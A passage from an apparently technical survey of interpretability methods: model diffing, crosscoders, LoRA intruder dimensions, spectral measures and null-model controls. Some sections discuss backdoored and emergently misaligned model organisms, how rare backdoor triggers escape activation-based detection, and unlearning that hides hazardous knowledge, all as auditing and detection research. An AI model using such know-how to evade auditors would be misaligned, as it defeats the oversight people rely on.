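A researcher can apply each of the methods described so far to two models and compare the results. This is easiest when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because each neuron in the copy corresponds to the neuron with the same number in the original. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so its effects should be more limited and may be easier to explain than a whole model.

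### The procedure

1. Run both models on identical tokens and record the same points in each. If the text includes answers to prompts, give both models the same finished answer to read. If each model writes its own, the text differs as well as the model.
2. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, and find which matrices changed and in which directions.
3. Compare each layer's mean activation vector.
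4. Compare the spectra, with the same number of tokens for each model.
5. Measure how much the leading principal directions overlap.
6. Compare neurons with the same number, both in their read and write vectors and in their activations on each token.
7. Train one dictionary of features on both models and look for features that only one of them uses.
8. Copy an activation from one model into the other while it runs, and check whether the behaviour follows. This is called patching.

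Chat models are trained on conversations in which special template tokens mark the start and end of each turn. A base model has had little or no training on these tokens, so it helps to record measurements on plain text and formatted conversations separately. The first few positions also need a separate record because narrow fine-tuning leaves some of its clearest traces at the start of a text, where the earlier protocol sets the first token aside because of massive activations.

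### Why equal entropy is not enough

Suppose a layer has four neurons. In the base model their variances are 4, 1, 0 and 0, and in the fine-tuned model they are 0, 0, 4 and 1, with no correlations in either. Both spectra have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so both models have a spectral entropy of 0.50 nats and an effective rank of 1.65, even though no neuron varies in both.

A measure of subspace overlap detects this. Let the columns of U be the base model's top k principal directions and the columns of V be the fine-tuned model's. Each entry of UᵀV is the cosine of the angle between one direction from each model, and the overlap is the sum of the squared entries divided by k:

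overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

The overlap is 1 when the two sets of directions span the same subspace and 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal, as they are in the example with k = 2. With k = 1, it is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, so (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.36.

Two random subspaces of k directions each have an average overlap of k / D, where D is the number of neurons. With 14,336 neurons, this average is 0.0035 for 50 directions and 0.5 for 7,168. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore far above chance when k is 50, but no higher than chance when k is 7,168.

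The overlap is also unstable when the kth and (k + 1)th eigenvalues are similar. If the base model's variances along three directions are 5, 1.01 and 1.00, and fine-tuning changes them to 5, 1.00 and 1.01, the second and third directions swap ranks. The overlap for k = 2 then falls from 1 to 0.5, although no variance has changed by more than 0.01. The share of the fine-tuned model's variance that lies in the base model's top k directions is more stable. In this example it is 85.6%, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model's own top two directions.

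What a layer does can change completely without the change showing up in either the spectrum or the overlap. For example, multiplying W_down by −1 reverses everything the layer adds to the residual stream but leaves the covariance matrix of the layer's outputs unchanged. The table shows how four changes would look in recordings of the MLP output on ordinary text.

| Change | Spectrum | Overlap | Mean | Match token by token |
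|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one fixed vector to every output | Same | 1 | Shifts | Same pattern, shifted |
| Move the variance to orthogonal directions | Same | Falls | May not change | Poor |
| Multiply W_down by −1 | Same | 1 | Reverses | Opposite sign |
| Add a response to a very rare trigger | Almost the same | About 1 | Almost the same | Good on nearly every token |

The first row matters most in practice because fine-tuning often produces a change close to it. Subtracting the mean before computing a spectrum removes any constant shift, so the two models' means have to be compared separately.

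### Intruder dimensions

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. It freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α / r)BA

Here r is the rank of the update and α is a scaling constant. For one MLP matrix in Llama 3 8B, an update of rank 16 has about 295,000 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has about 59 million.

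*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of pieces σuvᵀ. Each piece takes the input's component along v, scales it by σ, and outputs the result along u. The paper compares the directions of the ten pieces with the largest σ in each fine-tuned matrix with all the pretrained directions. It calls a direction an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every pretrained direction is below some threshold.

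An intruder dimension can lie within the space that the pretrained directions span. For example, a unit vector made of equal parts of 4,096 orthogonal directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.016 with each of them.

LoRA models had many intruder dimensions, while fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their top ten directions. In Llama 2 7B, intruders appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but a model trained on maths at rank 2,048 had none. Low rank makes intruders more likely because the whole update is confined to a few directions. If an update has a Frobenius norm of 8 and is spread evenly over its rank, each direction has a strength of 2 at rank 16 and 0.125 at rank 4,096. Only the rank-16 directions are likely to be comparable in strength to the strongest pretrained directions.

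Models with more intruder dimensions tended to show more forgetting, meaning they performed worse on what they could do before fine-tuning. Across training runs of RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. In Llama 2 7B, a newer and larger model, the correlation with forgetting was weaker (0.59).

Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether intruders cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In one Llama 2 model trained on maths, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening a pretrained direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This control makes the result convincing because it shows that the benefit depends on which direction is weakened.

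LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both did equally well on the new task. The exceptions were runs with high learning rates and a sequence of six tasks in which each task added its own intruder dimensions. Shuttleworth and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the updates and found that it could not explain the differences in behaviour.

### Weight spectra after post-training

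Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, barely changes the singular values of the weights. *GRRR* (2026) covers 29 transitions between checkpoints, through either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and reports nearly unchanged singular values even where the two models function differently, although the matrices themselves changed considerably. Training mainly shifted strength between directions, and the update blended into existing directions instead of adding new dominant ones.

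The effective rank of a model's weight matrices can barely change even when an update severely damages the model's performance, so a stable rank does not show that post-training is superficial. Wu and colleagues (2025) had concluded that it is superficial after finding that the effective rank of each weight matrix stayed at about 85% of its maximum. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) tests that inference by comparing real post-training with random updates in Qwen3-0.6B. Real post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13%. Adding a random update of the same size to every attention and MLP matrix changed it by only 0.5%, but accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The result was the same when the random update had exactly the singular values of the real one.

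So an update that barely changes the effective rank can either produce a working assistant or wreck the model, depending on the update's directions. The control shows that we can't use this measure to determine whether post-training is deep.

The effective rank of the update itself is a separate quantity, which *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) tracked in a small Qwen2.5 model, using LoRA updates with a maximum rank of 64. The median effective rank fell from 43.6 to 41.5 early in training, recovered to 42.6 and ended at 42.0. These changes are small, but they contradict the idea that preference tuning steadily collapses the update onto fewer directions.

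The singular values of a weight matrix don't determine the spectrum of its output activations. Suppose a matrix doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged, and the inputs have variances of 4 and 1. The outputs then have variances of 16 and 1, with an effective rank of 1.25. If fine-tuning swaps the two multipliers, the singular values are still 2 and 1, but the outputs both have a variance of 4 and the effective rank is 2.

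### Effective rank through three stages

Li and colleagues, who described the phases of pretraining, also measured activations during post-training. They used checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, an openly documented model trained from Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. The effective rank of the final layer's last-token vectors rose throughout supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR.

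They suggest that the rise under DPO comes from its loss, which has the same form as contrastive losses. Those losses train a model to separate a positive example from negative ones, and earlier work on vision models had linked them to more complex representations. For supervised fine-tuning, they suggest that the extra directions help the model memorise particular instructions and answers but make it less robust to other kinds of text.

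The evidence for that cost comes from a different model and a different comparison. Li and colleagues took checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from successive points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on one set of conversations. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached a lower loss on similar conversations, but their loss on a second dataset rose. The researchers also fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on the two datasets and had a judge compare the two models' answers. The win rate of the models fine-tuned on the conversations fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining went on. The experiment varied the amount of pretraining, so it doesn't show that the rise in effective rank during fine-tuning makes a model less robust.

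RLVR reduces the diversity of a model's answers. Li and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, on a set of competition maths problems. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model's pass@k was higher than before RLVR at 16 samples but lower at 256.

In a two-problem test, this can happen if training raises a model's success rate from 2% to 90% on the first problem but lowers it from 2% to zero on the second. The starting model's average pass@k is 28% at 16 samples and 99% at 256, while the trained model's is about 50% at both.

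A narrower range of answers is consistent with activations that spread over fewer directions. But Tülu 3.1 is one model trained with its stages in one order, so we can't separate the effect of RLVR from the effect of being the last stage. Repeating the training with the stages in a different order would help separate them. Comparing several runs would also help, by showing whether those with a larger fall in effective rank lose more diversity in their answers.

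### What is known about MLP activations

These results concern the final residual vector. No published study appears to have followed the spectrum of hidden MLP activations through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, so it is unknown whether the effective rank of these activations rises and falls in the same way. There also seems to be no published study of how curved manifolds change through these stages. A researcher could test this by fitting the weekday circle in a base model and checking whether it still controls the answer after each stage.

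The closest work is *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tracks entropy, effective rank and the share of near-zero activations at each layer. It interprets a fall in effective rank as confirmation that fine-tuning has displaced the broad set of directions learned in pretraining. But effective rank can fall while the directions stay the same, so a claim about displacement also requires measuring the overlap between the directions before and after fine-tuning. For example, if variances of 4 and 1 become 9 and 1 along the same two directions, the effective rank falls from 1.65 to 1.38 while the overlap remains 1.

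Tülu's checkpoints are public, so the missing measurement would take fairly little compute. It would require recording post-activations on the same text at each training stage, scaling each neuron's activations by the length of its write vector, and reporting the spectrum, the mean and the overlap with the base model for every layer.

### Dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder that covers two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same token and produces one list of feature strengths f. Each feature has two directions, b for the base model and c for the chat model, and the same strengths rebuild both activations (bias terms omitted):

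ĥ_base = f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + f_K b_K

ĥ_chat = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + f_K c_K

If a feature matters only to the chat model, its base direction should shrink to nothing. The usual score compares the lengths of the two directions:

½ × (1 + (|c| − |b|) / max(|c|, |b|))

A score of 1 means a feature is chat-only, 0 means it is base-only, and about 0.5 means it is shared. The original crosscoder adds a sparsity penalty of λf(|b| + |c|) for each feature, and Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can create false differences between the models in two ways.

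The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, λ is 0.5, and f is fixed at 1. For the chat model, the crosscoder minimises (1 − |c|)² + 0.5|c|, which gives |c| = 0.75. For the base model, it minimises (0.2 − |b|)² + 0.5|b|, which gives |b| = 0. The feature therefore scores 1 and looks chat-only, even though the concept is present in both models.

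The second is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a concept that is identical in both models as one shared feature with two directions of length 1, or as a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire on the same tokens. The penalty is 2λ either way, so the crosscoder may show two differences where there are none. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

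They introduced a check called latent scaling to catch both errors. It finds the multiple of a feature's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations, does the same for the chat model, and divides the first multiple by the second. A real chat-only feature should have a ratio of zero, but the ratio in the shrinkage example is 0.2. They also compute the ratio on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. In the example, this part is 0.2 in the base model and 0.25 in the chat model, and the high ratio of 0.8 shows that shrinkage is the cause.

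They applied this to the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed the check. A version called BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features per batch and has no length penalty. It had fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. BatchTopK avoids decoupling because two features would take up two of the limited places when one would do. The features that passed included ones for refusing harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

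The researchers then tested whether these features account for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat contributions of chosen features, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. For tokens 2 to 10 of a response, adding the higher-scoring half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while adding the lower-scoring half closed 6%.

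The crosscoder still misses much of the difference between the two models. Over full responses, the part of the chat activation that it failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than all of its features did. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on template tokens, and copying the chat model's activations at those tokens, without a dictionary, worked as well as the best half of the features or slightly better. A crosscoder also can't tell a new feature from an old one that now fires on different text, so it can't show whether fine-tuning creates anything new.

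Features can also be compared during training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) ranked features at successive checkpoints and found that the ranking settled early under supervised fine-tuning but kept shifting under reinforcement learning. This suggests that comparing only the first and last checkpoints could miss much of what reinforcement learning does.

### Does fine-tuning reuse existing neurons?

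Earlier research mostly found that fine-tuning redirects mechanisms a model already has. In 2023, Jain and colleagues argued that it mainly reweights existing components. In 2024, Lee and colleagues examined a GPT-2 model that had been trained with DPO to avoid toxic text. The model still had the MLP write vectors that promote toxic words, but it had learned to avoid activating them. Minder and colleagues describe the general claim as a hypothesis that still lacks conclusive evidence, and note that much of the earlier work used toy models or ad hoc techniques, such as focusing on one circuit.

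The neuron formula makes the question more precise. If a neuron's activation changes from a to a′ and its write vector from w to w′, the change in its contribution to the residual stream is

a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w)

The first term reuses the neuron's old output at a new time or strength, and the second adds a new output. Suppose fine-tuning raises a neuron's activation on some token from 0 to 2 and changes its write vector from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1). The first term is (2, 0) and the second is (0, 0.2), so nearly all the change comes from reuse. The activation may have changed because the neuron's read vectors changed or because its input from earlier layers changed. Running the fine-tuned neuron on the base model's input separates these two causes.

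In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known fault. Some had backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt sets off hidden behaviour. Others had emergent misalignment, where training on narrowly harmful data, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The rest had learned a trait subliminally, from seemingly unrelated data such as lists of numbers written by a model with that trait.

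In these models, fine-tuning reused neuron functions from pretraining. Comparing the fine-tuned models with their base models identified neurons behind the trained behaviour, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and led to auditing methods that work from the weights. Most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

Reuse makes sense for these faults. The pretraining data already contains plenty of reckless advice, so fine-tuning only needs to activate the relevant neurons more often. New functions would be less surprising after long reinforcement learning on a skill that is rare in that data, but we can't learn about that case from model organisms.

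Comparing activations can also select far more neurons than a person could inspect. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* compares activations to find "safety neurons" and tests them by patching. It identifies about 5% of neurons, which would be about 23,000 in a model the size of Llama 3 8B.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Model organisms may be unusually easy to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 of them, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The method runs the base and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of each of 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtracts the base model's residual-stream vectors from the fine-tuned model's at a middle layer, and averages the differences at each token position.

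These texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning data, but the average difference still revealed it. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, the tokens that the difference promoted included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding a multiple of the difference to the model's activations made it write about cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

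The researchers suspect that overfitting is the cause. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. Removing the constant difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which supports this explanation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well.

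An auditor may be able to detect a narrow fine-tune using any text at all, but success on model organisms is weaker evidence about a chat model trained on millions of varied examples. Shone and Dunlap's result on reuse has the same limitation, since the cases they studied are also narrow.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tracks the shift during training. A system prompt gives a teacher model some trait, and a student model is trained on data the teacher generates. Over the first 1,000 steps, the student's activations moved steadily towards the teacher's direction for the trait. When the teacher had a neutral prompt instead, the similarity between the student's activations and that direction stayed at about 0.1. Fine-tuning had in effect added a single steering vector. If that vector were the same on every token, it would not change the spectrum or the overlap.

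### Small changes in geometry, large changes in behaviour

A small geometric change can accompany a large change in behaviour. Suppose the final residual vector has length 100 and the model gives two answers a probability of 50% each. Suppose also that the difference between the answers' unembedding columns has length 3, and that fine-tuning adds a vector of length 1 to the residual vector in the direction of this difference. The residual vector changes by only 1%, but one answer now leads by 3 logits and its probability rises from 50% to 95%.

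A small change is more likely to have a large effect when fine-tuning reuses existing neurons. If a model already has neurons that promote refusals or risky investment advice, a slight change in when they fire can alter whole conversations, because every later token depends on the first few. Minder and colleagues found that the gap between the base and chat models' predictions was more than three times as large near the start of a response as over the full response.

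Backdoors are the extreme case of a change that is hard to detect from activations. If each of a layer's 14,336 neurons has variance 1, and one neuron gains an activation of 10 on one token in a million, it adds 0.0001 to the layer's total variance of 14,336. A recording of 143,000 tokens would probably not contain the trigger. Comparing the weights is more promising, since the changed read vector is present whether or not the trigger appears.

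A large change can also have little effect. Intruder dimensions are among the strongest directions in a fine-tuned matrix, yet weakening them hardly affected performance on the new task. An auditor who ranked differences by size alone would put these near the top and might miss a backdoor neuron. Patching gives a better ranking. Restoring the base model's value for one neuron or direction in the fine-tuned model shows whether the new behaviour depends on that change, and copying the fine-tuned value into the base model shows whether the change is enough to produce the behaviour.

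## Checking that a result is not an artefact

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability researchers can make the same mistake, because many of their methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose running the same method on a null model, which lacks the claimed structure, and comparing the results.

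### Seven controls

Each control removes one kind of structure and keeps the rest. If a result stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the control removed.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised model | Architecture and text | Everything the model learned |
| Random rotation of the activations | Spectrum and distances between points | Alignment with neurons |
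| Gaussian data with the same covariance | Mean, spectrum and correlations between neurons | Curves, clusters and sparsity |
| Shuffled labels | The activations | Their link to the labels |
| Random directions of matched size | Size of the intervention | Its particular direction |
| Second dataset | The model | Quirks of one body of text |
| Second training seed | Data and method | Accidents of one run |

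With B random versions of a control, the usual significance test is

p = (1 + number of random results at least as good as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random models does as well as the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. Méloux and colleagues point out that the test is valid for any number of random models, and that using few only limits how low p can go. A researcher who tests 32 layers at the 0.05 level will still get 1.6 false positives on average if no layer has a real effect.

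Rotating the recorded activations is a good check on claims about neurons. A researcher can describe the rotated coordinates with the same automated pipeline used for the neurons, then compare the scores of the two sets of descriptions. If the rotated coordinates score as well as the neurons, the scores are not evidence that neurons are the right unit. Rotation cannot be used to check a spectral measure, because it leaves all such measures unchanged.

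To make the Gaussian control, let m be the mean activation, let the columns of E be the principal directions, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Each artificial activation is

y = m + E√Λ z

where z is a list of independent standard normal numbers. For points on a ring of radius 1, this produces a round cloud with the same spectrum, and about 22% of its points are less than half a radius from the centre, where the ring has none. An estimate of intrinsic dimension should therefore rise from 1 to 2. If a supposed curve gives the same result in the real and artificial data, the covariance alone explains it.

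The idea comes from research on time series, where such artificial data are called surrogates. *Surrogate time series* describes the aim as finding "the least interesting explanation that cannot be ruled out". A plain Gaussian surrogate is a weak test for a ReLU layer, because the layer's activations are never negative and often zero, so they differ from Gaussian data even without any interesting structure. *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* describes surrogates that match the distribution of values as well as the linear correlations, and a version that matched each neuron's distribution would suit MLP layers better. No Gaussian surrogate tests for the arcs that appear in principal component plots whenever neighbouring values have similar vectors.

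Random directions can also be a misleading baseline. Suppose 100 of a stream's 4,096 directions have 90% of the variance. A direction chosen uniformly at random has on average only 2.4% of its squared length in those 100, so moving an activation along it produces a change that ordinary text rarely produces. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that the choice of random baseline can reverse a conclusion. The errors SAEs make when reconstructing an activation had seemed to disturb the model's predictions far more than random changes did, but they no longer looked abnormal against an improved random baseline.

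Using a second seed can mean retraining the dictionary, repeating the fine-tuning or pretraining another model. Only pretraining another model tests whether a finding holds for language models in general, and it is usually too expensive.

### Probes on random networks

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. Researchers often compare a probe's accuracy with that of guessing, but Méloux and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of probes on 100 randomly initialised models.

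They first used each layer of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random models. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random models.

They also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, this time keeping Pythia 160M's trained token embeddings and randomising only its blocks. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and after the random blocks it was still about 0.38. The trained model scored clearly higher than both by its final layers. Training therefore improved the representation of space in those layers, but comparing them only with guessing would have overstated the improvement, because some of the information was already in the embeddings.

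If a probe is no more accurate on a trained layer than on a random one, its accuracy is not evidence of anything the layer learned to compute, because random layers preserve much of their input. The trained layer may still contain the property, and the model may still use it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to predict whether the marked tokens in a passage activated the feature.

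The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. The scores in this control were close to chance, so the judge wasn't giving everything a high score.

An SAE could find sensible features in a random network because they were already in the text. Text is sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature values, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse features in new directions. In toy experiments, random MLPs also seemed to make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

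SAE researchers mostly accepted the result but disputed what it implied. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter noted that the sampled features from random models each responded to a single token. Such features are the easiest to describe and score. Another commenter blamed the evaluation methods and predicted that features from random networks would prove much worse on closer inspection. Bricken and colleagues had tried a random one-layer model in 2023 and could make little sense of the features that responded to more than one token.

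Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but not in random models. Their result means that a high average score can't establish that SAEs have learned anything from a trained model, though they say explicitly that it doesn't mean SAEs learn nothing.

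A commenter in the same discussion defends another reading, that SAEs may learn features of the data more than features of the model. The model would then represent such features without using them. Interventions are the natural way to test this, but they need controls too.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, they froze the dictionary directions at their random starting values. In a softer version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

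| Test | Fully trained | Best reported baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one property of a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The directions in the softer version are not fully random, because they still have plenty of room to learn. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. These are real losses, but both scores are still surprisingly good for random directions.

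Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth design recovered 43%. They call their work a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs".

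These controls matter for neurons as well. Tigges and colleagues reported 95% accuracy for their neuron descriptions on a similar test, but without a score for rotated coordinates, we don't know how much of that accuracy depends on the neurons.

### Explanations that change with the text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences in different datasets that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Those from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking documents and business cards out of bags and pockets. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear but different function for the neuron.

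Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where neighbouring sentences tend to be similar. Moving far enough in any direction would then lead to a cluster of related sentences, but the cluster depends on the dataset.

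Bolukbasi and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against MLP neurons than people sometimes assume, because their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. That vector has no privileged basis, so we would expect random directions to look about as meaningful as the coordinates. Repeating the blind comparison on MLP post-activations would be a much better test of the recent claims about neurons.

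*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote a particular next token may not be subject to the illusion, because their effect should be the same in any context. The paper drew each neuron's prompts from at least two parts of a varied text collection, but acknowledges that a neuron could still respond in only one kind of text.

The second dataset should therefore contain a different kind of text, not just different documents. testingthewaters suggests gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself.

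### Several explanations of one network

More data doesn't help to choose between explanations that all fit perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) searched exhaustively for explanations of a small MLP that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits that reproduced the MLP's behaviour perfectly, with about 536 possible interpretations each, or roughly 45,000 combinations. A second search started from a candidate algorithm, looked for neurons that implement it, and found 159 perfect mappings. Larger networks had more valid explanations.

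Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available evidence can't determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues' later paper on dead salmons gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly when everything outside the circuit is set to zero, and so does a circuit with only B. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since the two are the same size.

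A different intervention rules out the explanation that mentions only B. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but that explanation predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts every such result. The completeness score that Arora and colleagues used would also reject A alone, because removing A does not change the output. But in a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

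An explanation may not need to be unique if the goal is to predict or change a model's behaviour, since any circuit that does so reliably may be good enough. Uniqueness matters more for claims that rule out alternatives, such as "the model stores this fact in layer 15". The XOR network is also tiny, and the exhaustive search used to find its many explanations is impossible in a language model.

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical. They are replying to researchers who think that better methods will fix these problems without a general statistical framework. They don't ask for statistical tests in exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Controls can also take little extra work, since rotating activations or resampling documents reuses recordings that the researcher already has.

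### An imagined audit

Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model into an assistant, and the effective rank of the post-activations in one layer of 14,336 neurons falls from 900 to 700. An auditor wants to know whether fine-tuning made the layer use fewer directions.

Before running anything, it helps to calculate how small a change could lower the effective rank from 900 to 700. One new direction is enough if it takes 7.7% of the total variance and the others keep their relative shares. The drop could therefore mean that the layer lost hundreds of weak directions or gained a single strong one.

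The auditor applies the following controls in order, keeping each correction for the next row. All the numbers are invented.

| Competing explanation | Control | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | First measurement | 900 | 700 |
| Each model read its own answers | Give both the same finished text | 910 | 760 |
| A few special tokens dominate | Drop the first position and extreme tokens | 920 | 780 |
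| Fine-tuning rescaled some neurons | Multiply activations by write-vector length | 880 | 755 |
| The sample is too small or uneven | Use more documents and resample them | 880 ± 15 | 755 ± 15 |
| One new direction has a large variance | Drop the largest eigenvalue from each | 890 | 875 |

The check on special tokens is necessary because of massive activations. In the layers that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found to be compressed, the measured entropy was almost equal to the upper limit implied by the length of the first token's vector. In this audit, special tokens explain little of the fall in entropy.

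Most of the remaining difference disappears when the largest eigenvalue, which accounts for 5.2% of the fine-tuned layer's variance, is removed. The gap of 15 that is left is within the sampling error. If the gap had stayed large, the auditor would have compared the unscaled eigenvalues to see which directions had lost variance.

The auditor next looks at how the value along the new direction varies across tokens. It is high on every token of the assistant's answers and near zero elsewhere. Subtracting the overall mean didn't remove this shift because the shift affects only some tokens.

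To test whether any weight change of this size would have the same effect, the auditor adds 20 random updates to the base model. None brings the effective rank below 850, so p is 0.048. Repeating the fine-tuning with two other seeds produces the direction again, but so does fine-tuning on unrelated conversations. This suggests that the direction reflects the chat format rather than anything specific to the company's data.

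The last check is whether the model uses the direction. Removing it lowers the probability that the model ends its answer at the right place from 90% to 30%. As a control, the auditor adds random vectors with the same length as the change that the removal makes at each token, and the probability stays above 85% every time. Removing a random direction would be an unfair comparison, because a random direction has on average about 745 times less variance. Adding the shift to the base model doesn't make it end its answers properly, so the direction is necessary for this behaviour but not sufficient.

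The evidence supports the claim that the layer gained one direction, which marks the assistant's answers and helps the model end them. When the auditor started, the layer had seemed to use 200 fewer directions.

### What each method can support

"Location" in the table means that a method can show which component or layer is involved, even if another component could do the same job.

| Method | Spread of variance | Meaning | Location | Causal use | Known blind spot |
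|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest passages and descriptions | No | Partly | No | No | Rare triggers, moderate activations and other kinds of text |
| Vocabulary readout or J-lens | No | Output side only | No | No | Effects that depend on context or never become words |
| SAEs and transcoders | No | Partly | No | Only with interventions | Absorbed features, and good scores on random networks |
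| Neuron circuits | No | With descriptions | Yes | Yes, for the tested task | Other circuits that fit equally well |
| Causal tracing | No | No | Where information passes | Yes | Which layer is best to edit |
| Editing weights with ROME | No | No | No | Shows what an edit can change | Where the original fact was stored |
| Spectral entropy and participation ratio | Yes | No | No | No | Which directions the variance lies along |
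| Intrinsic dimension | Along curved surfaces | No | No | No | Changes with scale, sample size and vocabulary |
| Fitted curves | Within the curve | Yes, for a chosen variable | Partly | Only with interventions | Variables that nobody thought to look for |
| Base and fine-tuned comparison | Changes only | Partly | Where the models differ | Only with patching | Hidden triggers absent from the text |
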